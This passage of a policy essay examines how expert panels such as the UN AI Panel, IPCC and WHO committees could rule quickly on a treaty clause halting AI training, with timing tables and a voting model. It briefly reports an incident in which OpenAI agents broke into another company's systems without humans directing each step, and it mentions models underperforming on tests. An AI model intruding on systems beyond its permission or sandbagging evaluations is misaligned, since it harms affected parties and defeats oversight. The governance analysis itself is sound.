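Tucker and colleagues also say that OpenAI's competitors were quick to publicise incidents of their own, and that stories of startling machine behaviour help to hype the models. If so, a company's admissions are not always more trustworthy evidence than its boasts, because admissions can also promote its models.

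### Ties to funders

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed reported in *Byline Times*, a British news outlet, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly.

A tie to a company's funder differs from a stake in the company, and it is hard to say which way it would push a panel member. A donor with money in OpenAI might prefer a gentle brief, a donor with money in Anthropic might welcome a harsh brief about OpenAI, and a donor who gives out of fear of AI might want an alarming one. The brief was not noticeably kind to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot judge any of this without itemised declarations of interest.

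Other connections are public. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Barral, whose employer competes with OpenAI, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works at a research lab of Microsoft, which has invested billions in OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Wright adds that Bengio has urged the industry to adopt the precautionary principle, under which companies take protective measures before science has proved a product dangerous.

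None of this is improper on a panel that writes assessments, and a panel without such people would know much less. If the panel had to rule on OpenAI, though, the company could ask Barral and Bengio to stand aside, and its rivals could ask the same of Tadesse. The UN's terms for members also make such conflicts likely. A UN official said that members receive no pay, according to Citizen Portal, so most of them need another employer. The official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest. Member states set the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, as Oweke notes, but the UN AI Panel has to write its own.

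### Could the brief have served as a ruling?

The brief could not have served as a ruling under the example clause, which would stop training once a model "can carry out AI research without human help". The incident concerned breaking into computer systems, a skill that is at most a part of AI research.

An incident has one advantage over a test as evidence. When a model fails a test, evaluators must wonder whether it was holding back, but agents that have broken into a company's systems can evidently do it. The Panel's statement that no human directed the individual steps comes close to meeting the second half of the clause, but falls short because people at OpenAI had set the task, built the test environment and supplied the computing power. A body ruling on the clause would have to decide whether any of that counts as human help, but the Panel was writing an assessment and could just describe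 what happened.

If the parties had instead written a clause that stopped training when a developer's agents compromised another company's systems without human direction, the Panel's account would have been enough to show that the condition was met. But OpenAI had confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so the parties could have applied the clause without a panel two months earlier, with much the same result. The brief added most on matters still in dispute, such as whether training had given the agents goals of their own, but on these the Panel expressed concern without reaching a conclusion.

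To turn that concern into a ruling, the Panel would have needed a yes-or-no question, a standard of proof, the power to inspect OpenAI's records directly, and a hearing at which OpenAI could contest the evidence. This process might well have taken longer than 62 days.

Someone would also have needed a duty to act on the Panel's answer. World leaders had the brief in September, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after its release. But the Panel's briefs formally inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in May 2027.

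## How quickly can expert bodies reach a ruling?

The UN AI Panel published its September brief 62 days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, which is quick by the standards of international science. Whether that would be quick enough for a halt depends on the deadline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period that could serve as one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that had finished a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next generation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage that sets the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and lets a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.

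Amodei opposes pausing AI development, so his wait is not a halt trigger, but it concerns nearly the same event as the example clause about AI research without human help. He writes that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to. If the law required such a wait, a panel would have two or three months to examine the finished model and rule before that model did any work on its successor.

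The window could be much shorter. Anthropic has committed to only 14 days, though it may extend the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In 14 days a panel could hold a hearing or commission a new test, but probably not both.

Waiting for a panel would delay AI progress only slightly. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A wait therefore looks short enough to accept for the sake of a ruling,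 but it would be a poor substitute for a halt. Lifland's estimate also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he admits is generous. If it did, a panel that covered several companies would face a queue of overlapping cases.

### How long existing panels take

Most of the bodies proposed as models for AI could not come close to meeting a 90-day deadline. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years, and that of its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, at three. A panel might answer an urgent question faster than its regular cycle, but one such request still took the IPCC 34 months. Governments at the Paris climate conference invited it in December 2015 to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and it delivered the report in October 2018. Much of that time went on successive drafts and outside review, and governments then had to approve the summary line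 by line.

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace some of the slowness to how states set these bodies up. A panel created by the UN General Assembly has the formal backing of every member state, but the Assembly can take years to address a new issue. They contrast this with a group of 15 to 20 marine scientists, created by several UN agencies among themselves, that meets quickly on new threats such as plastic in the oceans. The group's recommendations then have to pass through multiple agencies, which uses up some of the time saved.

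The two AI bodies are much faster. The first full edition of the AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, but its writers decided later that year that an annual report was too slow. They published two shorter "key updates", on 15 October and 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). They explain in the first update's abstract, on the website of the Quebec AI institute Mila, that AI can change significantly within months and "sometimes weeks".

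The updates saved time mainly by covering less. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025) deals only with technical safeguards and risk management. It lists thirteen writers, compared with more than thirty for the full 2026 edition, though advisers from thirty countries still commented on it. A ruling on one clause about one model would cover even less.

An evaluator working inside a company has been faster than either AI body. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, which also examined OpenAI's incident, assess its models and safety practices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, at most five weeks later. It covers how far AI is speeding up AI research, which is close to the subject of the example clause. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed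 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. An outside panel would have received METR's conclusion promptly but had little means of checking it.

### What a delay costs

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. If the doubling continued at that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a delay of *t* months. That is a factor of about 1.5 over the 62 days that the Panel's brief took, and about 10 over a year.

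| Process | Time | Growth in time horizon at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment cycle | 6 to 7 years | More than a million times |
| IPBES assessment cycle | About 3 years | About 1,000 times |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C, from invitation to delivery | 34 months | About 700 times |
| AI Safety Report, full edition | 1 year | 10 times |
| AI Safety Report, from the January 2025 edition to the first key update | About 8.5 months | 5 times |
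| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| UN AI Panel's brief, from OpenAI's confirmation | 62 days | 1.5 times |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | 5 weeks at most | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | 1.1 times |

The last column illustrates delay and is not a forecast. The figures in the top three rows aren't realistic, and show only that a body on a climate timetable would be ruling on models that developers had long since replaced. The lower rows are more useful. If a panel took 62 days, the best models at the end might handle tasks 50% longer than the best models could at the start. That would seldom turn a clear no into a clear yes, but it could easily decide a borderline case. A panel that reported once a year would be describing a different generation of models.

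The doubling time is itself open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, a range frontier models passed some time ago, so it distorts estimates of the past trend more than forecasts for the next few months.

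*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more damaging objection. It compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, it finds that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If the true doubling time in real research were twice METR's, at 7.2 months, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.2 during a 62-day delay and 3.2 over a year. An annual report would still be too slow, but a two-month ruling would seem comfortably fast enough.

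### The WHO's emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most tested procedure for getting a quick yes or no with the help of scientists. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The treaty defines this as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Like the example clause, the definition is short, and people can argue over most of its words.

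A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event on its territory may qualify. The Director-General keeps a standing roster of experts, and each state can have one person added to it. For each event, the Director-General picks a suitable committee from the roster, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The committee can meet by video. The affected state may present its views, but the treaty does not let it request a postponement to do so. After the committee gives its advice, the Director-General makes the decision, and must consider that advice, the scientific evidence and the risk of disrupting international traffic.

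A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations to states on matters such as screening travellers or sharing data. The treaty defines these as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Their lack of binding force must be part of why governments tolerate such a quick procedure, and it is the biggest difference from a capability trigger, where a yes would be binding.

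The committee on Covid-19 first met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, asked the members to continue the next day, but they were still divided. According to their statement, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros waited until 30 January, when he reconvened the committee, found almost all its members in favour, and declared the emergency the same day.

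That week mattered because the WHO's count of confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January. Some of the increase came from laboratories catching up with earlier infections, but at face value the count doubled more than three and a half times in seven days. METR's AI time horizons take over a year to double that many times, and would grow by only about 5% in the eight days from the first meeting to the declaration. So a body that worked at the WHO's pace could meet, disagree, ask for more evidence and meet again several times within Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

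In June 2022, the committee advised against declaring the mpox outbreak an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against a declaration and six were in favour. Tedros, the Director-General, had the power to decide alone and declared an emergency two days later. A body that ruled by majority would have decided against a declaration, and one that needed consensus would not have reached a decision.

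The chair of the AI Safety Report has a similar power to settle disagreements, but one government commissioned him. The WHO's member states elect the Director-General, which gives the office a better claim to overrule the experts. Electing the Director-General also makes the decision partly political, and one who needs the affected state's cooperation has a reason to be cautious.

An expert committee can deliberate quickly and still rule late if officials are slow to convene it. The WHO reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, did not convene a committee until 6 August. The committee met for two days, and Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, more than four months after the outbreak was reported. A halt clause could fail in the same way if the official with the power to refer a model to the panel had reasons to wait, or if only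 the developer knew that the model existed. A compulsory wait partly avoids the first problem because it begins when training ends, so nobody has to decide that the case is serious enough. The developer would still have to report that training had ended, much as a state must report an outbreak.

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for most parties, though the United States had rejected them. They add a graver category, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely or are likely to, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems. The Director-General still decides after hearing a committee. States agreed on this higher level, although the divided committee members of January 2020 had wanted one below the full emergency. A panel ruling on AI might well ask for a lower level too, because panels with only a yes-or-no choice tend to delay a yes.

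### Rapid expert consultations

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, tried another way to work quickly during the pandemic. Its ordinary studies commonly take more than a year. In early 2020, at the government's request, the Academies formed a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases, led by the physician Harvey Fineberg. The committee began to answer officials' questions with "rapid expert consultations", which were letters of a few pages. A handful of specialists wrote each letter and a few others reviewed it.

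The letters are good examples of what scientists can responsibly say within days. On 1 April 2020 Fineberg answered a White House question about whether the virus could spread through conversation as well as coughs and sneezes. He wrote that the limited research available was consistent with the virus spreading in the fine particles that people breathe out. A letter of 8 April on whether home-made fabric masks protect other people reported that nobody had studied people wearing such masks in ordinary life, so the evidence was limited and indirect.

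Neither letter contained a ruling. The officials who had asked still had to decide what to tell the public, and describing the evidence as "limited and indirect" does not settle whether people should wear masks. In the WHO's procedure, the Director-General makes that final decision. If a panel on AI could produce only letters of this kind, a treaty would need to give someone a similar role, or fix in advance how much evidence is enough to find that a halt trigger has been met.

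The WHO committees and the Academies' letters were quick for much the same reasons. The experts were already on a list or a standing committee when the question arrived, the question was narrow, and governments did not have to agree on the wording. Just as important, the experts could answer on incomplete evidence. On 1 February 2016 the WHO declared an emergency over clusters of babies born with abnormally small heads in areas where Zika was spreading. Scientists strongly suspected the virus but had not yet shown that it was the cause. American health officials concluded in April that it was.

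A panel on AI could easily copy most of this, but getting access to the evidence would be harder. Foreign laboratories can study a virus once it spreads beyond a government that would prefer not to discuss it, whereas a new AI model sits on its developer's computers. METR's assessment took only weeks because METR already had access. A panel that had to negotiate for access after a case arose could use up all of Amodei's wait before it ran a test.

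### The price of speed

Expert bodies that work quickly cut review first. Oweke notes that the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES allow extensive checking of drafts, and that the UN AI Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Less scrutiny of a brief leads to an occasional correction, but after a ruling, the losing company or government would look for errors that a second reader might have caught. Amodei wants any government decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret judgements, and such a process takes time.

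Haste can also damage a body's reputation if it proves, or merely seems, unnecessary. Chan declared an emergency over swine flu on 25 April 2009, the day her committee first met. Governments spent heavily on vaccines and drugs, but the pandemic proved milder than many had feared. The WHO had kept the committee members' names secret to shield them from pressure, which made it easy to suspect that drug companies had prompted the declaration. In 2011 an independent review, which Fineberg also chaired, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. A panel that halted training within days would attract similar suspicions about its members' ties to rival companies, and the members would have had little time to disclose those ties.

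Quick rulings also get reversed more often, and the harm depends on which way the first ruling was wrong. The WHO initially declined to declare an international emergency over Covid-19 and over mpox in 2022, then declared one in each case within about a month. The delays did harm, but the WHO could still act on its later decisions. If a panel wrongly cleared an AI model, the model could spend that month working on its successor. A panel short of time would therefore do better to extend the wait than to issue a hurried no, if the treaty allowed it.

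A hasty yes is easier to reverse. The WHO limits temporary recommendations to three months partly so that the Director-General must review the evidence again and a mistaken declaration can lapse without anyone having to admit the mistake. Renewals can still keep recommendations in place for years. The WHO declared an emergency over the spread of polio in May 2014, renewed its recommendations every few months, and still had them in force in 2025.

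## What happens when governments must approve the text?

The WHO's committees and the National Academies worked quickly partly because no government had to agree to their wording. The IPCC, by contrast, cannot publish a report's summary until its 195 member governments agree on every sentence. People who propose an IPCC for AI often hope for the authority this brings, since a government can't easily disown a sentence it helped write. A ruling on a halt trigger could have the same authority if the governments approved it.

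### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and governments agree on it in plenary. Governments therefore settle what the report will cover before the authors start to write. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of experts, whom governments elect for each cycle, selects among them. The bureau weighs expertise against geography, gender and discipline, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which proposes that a leading AI research conference borrow from the procedure. Authors settle their own disagreements by discussion and do not vote.

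IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review. The first is for outside experts, the second for experts and governments, and the third for governments alone, according to *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that reports from inside the IPCC's closed meetings.

Government delegates and lead authors then meet to approve the text. They accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, as a whole. They go through the few dozen pages of the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Any delegation can object to a sentence. If the discussion stalls, the chair sends the objectors and some authors to a side room to find wording everyone can accept. The meeting moves on once nobody objects.

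IPCC procedures give the authors some protection. The summary must be consistent with the underlying report, and the lead authors are there to say when a proposed change would break that rule. A government will therefore find it much easier to make a true sentence vaguer, or delete it, than to insert a false one. If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, those that disagree can have their views recorded. They seldom do, presumably because a summary with open dissent in it would lose much of its authority.

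### What governments have changed

The IPCC came fairly close to ruling in Madrid in November 1995, when governments met to approve a summary on whether human influence on the climate had become detectable. Five years earlier, the IPCC had expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more. The authors now proposed writing that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, resisted, and delegates tried one adjective after another until they settled on "discernible". The approved finding was weaker but recognisably the same, and it greatly influenced climate policy.

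In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation, meaning ways of cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter. Delegates and authors spent about two hours in a side room on his part of the summary, and could agree only by removing whatever made any government uncomfortable. They cut about three quarters of the text, and Stavins suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, where the same sentences might help or hurt them.

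In the same week, governments removed figures that grouped global emissions by country income. Some middle-income countries feared that the grouping would be used to argue for giving them new obligations. Yet the approved summary kept the estimate that ambitious climate policy would slow consumption growth by only about 0.06 percentage points a year, before counting the benefits of a cooler climate. Many governments could have found that estimate awkward. Stavins also pointed out that the full report kept everything removed from the summary.

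That last safeguard would do little for a panel ruling on AI. The missing paragraphs on climate cooperation can still be read in the chapter, but if a treaty gives legal force only to the text that governments approve, a panel's unapproved chapter on what a model can do would not stop a training run.

Approval sessions also often run late. The 2022 session for the next mitigation summary overran by two days and was the longest the IPCC had held. In March 2023 governments allowed five days to approve the synthesis report, which draws together the findings of a whole cycle, and needed seven. A two-day delay matters little in a cycle that lasts years, but it would matter more in Anthropic's 14-day wait.

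### Does approval weaken the findings?

Berlin was not typical. Katharine Mach, Patrick Freeman and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in a 2016 study in the journal *Science Advances*. They found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by between 17% and 53% in recent assessments, except in politically sensitive passages on which governments failed to agree. In the one summary they followed through every stage, most of the changes came before the final meeting, as authors responded to written comments. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped to run part of the IPCC, so they knew the process from the inside and probably valued it, but their counts are still better evidence than anecdotes. Word counts don't show whether the added words made a finding clearer or harder to see.

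Other researchers attribute much of the caution to the scientists themselves. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with later outcomes and found that scientists had more often understated change than exaggerated it. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which make researchers more afraid of raising a false alarm than of warning too late. If they are right, removing governments from the approval process would not eliminate the bias towards caution, and a panel of AI scientists with the same habits would be prone to miss the crossing of a halt trigger.

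The political scientist Hannah Hughes treats the drafting of IPCC reports as a political struggle from the outline onwards, in which countries with more scientists and larger delegations have more say. Kari De Pryck, of the University of Geneva, has studied how authors and governments agreed on the summary of the 2014 synthesis report. The negotiation over that summary includes the closest parallel to a halt trigger. The UN climate treaty commits its parties to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define the word. The authors drafted a box of information to help governments judge what counts as dangerous, without ruling on the question themselves. Governments could not agree on the box and dropped it from the summary.

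Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists, some of whom liked the idea of an IPCC-style body to compare separately built models of AI risk. They also warn that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They argue that an AI body would face similar pressure because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down what their systems might do.

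Jackson and colleagues add that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change. That is weaker support for their warning, since the scientists' own restraint could explain it. What happened in Berlin and to the box on dangerous interference better supports the warning about pressure. They see no easy way to avoid such pressure. A body with broad membership has more legitimacy but gives more people a chance to apply pressure, while a small specialist body may work better but struggle to win trust or get access to information.

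### What approval buys

The case for approval is that it makes the findings partly the governments' own, which partly addresses Oweke's worry about science that governments ignore. A delegate who has spent a week arguing over a summary is also likely to understand it and be able to explain it at home.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, says IPCC authors took part in workshops for the first "global stocktake", the review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. They pushed back when countries made claims that the IPCC's reports contradicted. Hare told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable that they managed to "anchor the fact that the world hasn't done enough".

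But governments have also backed away from texts they approved. In October 2018 they accepted the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to note it. Climate Analytics (2025) writes that many countries with fossil fuel interests also fought to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the first stocktake. They failed, perhaps partly because they had already approved those conclusions, but approving them clearly had not persuaded these countries to support them.

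Approval makes a finding harder to dispute, but it does not oblige a government to act on the finding and does little to bind the next government. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the IPCC among them. Earlier American governments had joined in approving all six IPCC assessments.

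The IPCC is not a treaty, so a state cannot formally leave it and can only stop taking part. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal reports that the United States had already missed two plenary sessions in 2025, the first it had ever missed, and paid nothing that year. It had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. At least 55 people writing the current reports work at American institutions and joined through other channels, but the American government will have no say over the wording as long as it stays away.

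The IPCC can keep working when a government stays away, because consensus requires only the governments that attend. Its summaries may even become easier to agree on. A halt panel would not benefit in the same way if the United States withdrew, because it would lose the power to halt OpenAI or Anthropic along with an objector.

### A dispute over dates

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In each earlier cycle, they took between seven months and just under two years to settle this, according to Carbon Brief.

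Governments disagree over whether the IPCC should finish all three reports in time for the second global stocktake, which ends in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want it to. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four possible timelines. The last report would appear in September or October 2028 under the quickest two and in July 2029 under the slowest. That difference of less than a year is enough to determine whether the findings on impacts and mitigation reach the stocktake.

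Those who want a slower schedule have a respectable argument. Overlapping reviews are hard on governments with few specialists, and an earlier cut-off for new research shuts out scientists in poorer countries, who often take longer to get published. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments on inclusivity are legitimate. Delay is a useful tactic partly because outsiders can't easily tell obstruction from legitimate concerns.

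A few governments were enough to cause the deadlock. At the first of these meetings, in January 2024, most governments accepted the faster timetable but a few "strenuously objected", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* report on the session. In March 2026 governments could not approve the minutes of their three previous meetings. Germany and others wanted a clearer record of who had taken which side. India replied that under consensus it does not matter how many countries speak for or against a position, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

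In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time running to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next reports. They could not agree on a budget either, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session. When it resumed online in December, governments approved money for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Skea had warned in April that the reports could all appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading", because work will continue under very difficult conditions.

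None of this required anyone to dispute a scientific finding. The authors are still writing, and their reports may be excellent. A government that expects to dislike a conclusion can fight over the agenda, the budget or the date. On those matters, the authors have no right to object that a change contradicts the evidence.

### Who could block a halt ruling?

Suppose a treaty would halt training in the United States, China and Britain, and a panel finds that a new model "can carry out AI research without human help". If the panel followed IPCC procedure, an unwilling government could try to stop or delay the ruling at every stage.

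| Stage | What an unwilling government could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Demand that the panel first define "AI research" or "human help" | Governments argue about the clause while training continues |
| Choosing experts | Object to people with ties to a rival state or company | The panel starts late or lacks people who know the model |
| Gathering evidence | Decline to make a developer open its systems | The panel relies on what the developer has published |
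| Reviewing drafts | Ask for more time to consult | Any waiting period runs out |
| Budget and calendar | Withhold agreement on funds or a meeting date | No session takes place |
| Approving the finding | Object, or accept only vaguer wording | No ruling, or a sentence that is neither a yes nor a no |

Vague wording is the hardest of these dangers to notice. Delegates might all accept that the model "can carry out substantial parts of AI research with limited human involvement". The authors could not object to this wording because it would be true, but it would not trigger the halt clause, so training would continue. Delegates in Madrid could settle for "discernible" because no legal duty depended on the word.

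The number of governments with a veto also matters. If all 195 had to approve the text, a government that did not want to be seen protecting its own company could ask an ally to object. Requiring approval only from the three states where training would stop removes that possibility, but leaves the veto with the governments that have the most to lose. The government whose company built the model would be the most likely to use it. A government whose companies had fallen behind might gladly approve a halt for everyone, whatever the evidence. Readers could therefore learn little about the model from either a veto or an approval.

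Leaving the affected states out of the approval would solve this problem but defeat the purpose, because a halt in three countries needs the cooperation of those three, and approval by the other 192 can't replace it. Climate change, by contrast, needs action from nearly every country, so each government's approval of a summary helps.

Drafters could instead reverse the default, so that training stops unless governments agree that the model lacks the capability. The developer's home government could then no longer block a halt, but any other government could prolong one. A rival could keep a harmless model out of use by refusing to approve the finding that cleared it. Few states with a leading AI company would sign a treaty on those terms.

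No government reviews the UN AI Panel's findings, so the panel avoids these problems, but it also forgoes whatever commitment approval brings. The IPCC's methodology reports may offer a way to keep some of both benefits. These reports, which are separate from its assessments, set out how countries should calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments agree on the method, and each country's figures then follow from it without going back to the plenary for approval. The parties to a halt treaty could likewise agree, before anyone knew whose model would be judged first, on the line-by-line wording of the tests, the meaning of "human help" and the strength of evidence required. The panel could then apply the agreed method without asking governments to approve its findings.

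Agreement would be easier to get at that point, because no government could be sure whether a strict test would hurt its own companies or a rival's, but it might still be slow. Governments could not agree on even the outline of a methodology report on carbon removal in Hangzhou in March 2025, and they settled it in Lima that October. In AI, seven months is long enough for a test to become too easy, and each new version would need the governments' approval again.

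## How should panel members decide when they disagree?

Even if governments settled in advance what the tests are and what "human help" means, the scientists applying them would sometimes disagree, as the WHO's mpox advisers did when they split nine to six. A panel should choose its rule for settling disagreements before it sees the first model, because members who already know how a vote will fall tend to favour the rule that gives the result they want.

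International science panels usually seek consensus, which in practice means nobody objects strongly enough to block a finding. Velasco and colleagues list slow and politically contentious decisions among the drawbacks of consensus at the IPCC. A panel can vote instead. IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, and the EU's scientific panel on AI both let a majority decide, and a treaty could require a larger majority, such as two-thirds. The members could also advise a chair who decides alone. Under any of these rules, the panel can publish the dissenters' reasons next to its ruling.

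### Nine members and one model

Suppose nine members must rule on whether a new model "can carry out AI research without human help". Each member is right 60% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. These figures are invented, but the accuracy is set low because a panel would spend most of its time on cases where the evidence was unclear.

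If the model has the capability, the chance that exactly *k* members vote yes is C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the nine members. If the model lacks it, 0.6 and 0.4 swap places. Adding up the chances for every vote count high enough gives the results below.

| Who must vote yes for a halt | Real crossings caught | False halts among models that lack the capability |
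|---|---|---|
| The chair alone | 60% | 40% |
| A simple majority (5 of 9) | 73% | 27% |
| Two-thirds (6 of 9) | 48% | 10% |
| Everyone (9 of 9) | 1% | 0.03% |

A two-thirds rule, which requires one more vote than a simple majority, cuts false halts from 27% to 10%, but the panel then misses more than half of the real crossings. A yes from the panel is stronger evidence under this rule, because it is about five times as likely when the model has the capability as when it lacks it, compared with less than three times under a simple majority. Unanimity reduces false halts mainly by making all halts less likely, including correct ones.

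A real panel that worked by consensus would agree more often than the bottom row suggests, because its members would talk to each other and doubters might give way. Outsiders could not tell whether the doubters had changed their minds or got tired. The top row similarly understates how well a chair would do, since a chair who hears the other eight members and follows the majority does as well as a majority vote. The chair's power matters only when the chair overrules the members, so the parties would need a reason to expect the chair to know better.

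### The jury theorem and its weak point

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the panel grows, counting only odd sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right 73% of the time, and the majority on a panel of 99 is right 98% of the time.

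Larger panels do worse if the members are more often wrong than right, which could happen when they judge a new kind of system. Skill can also matter more than numbers. Three members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in 78% of cases, more often than nine members who are each right 60% of the time. A small panel of the best people seems preferable only if whoever designs it can identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that designers seldom know who the best people are, and that any proxy, such as a degree, may mislead.

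The theorem's weak point is its assumption that members' errors are independent. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but their errors will still be correlated if the same things influenced them all. Members of an AI panel would read results from the same few evaluators. Many would have trained or worked at the same companies, where colleagues may have picked up the same opinions about what models can do. They might share the assumption, for instance, that a model that fails at month-long projects cannot do research. If they asked AI assistants to summarise the evidence, they would be relying on systems trained on much the same text.

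This can do a lot of damage, as a small change to the example shows. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, but they all rely on one set of test results. In three cases out of four, the results point to the right answer, and each member is right 70% of the time. In the fourth, the results mislead, perhaps because the model performed below its ability or had already seen the questions, and each member is right only 30% of the time.

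A majority of nine is now right 70% of the time, which is hardly worse than before. But a majority of 99 is right only 75% of the time, instead of 98%, and adding more members would not help, because the panel can't be more accurate than its evidence. The two-thirds rule also lets through false halts 20% of the time instead of 10%, since bad evidence tends to mislead many members at once.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem without assuming it, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. For a halt panel, this means that adding a tenth member helps less than running a second, separately designed test, and that a lopsided vote can be weaker evidence than it looks.

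All of these results assume that the question has a right answer before anyone votes. Whether a model can finish a given project unaided does have one, but it is doubtful that whether restarting a crashed machine counts as "human help" does. Where there is no right answer, the majority's decision settles the question only because the treaty gives it that authority.

### Eighteen experts and two flu papers

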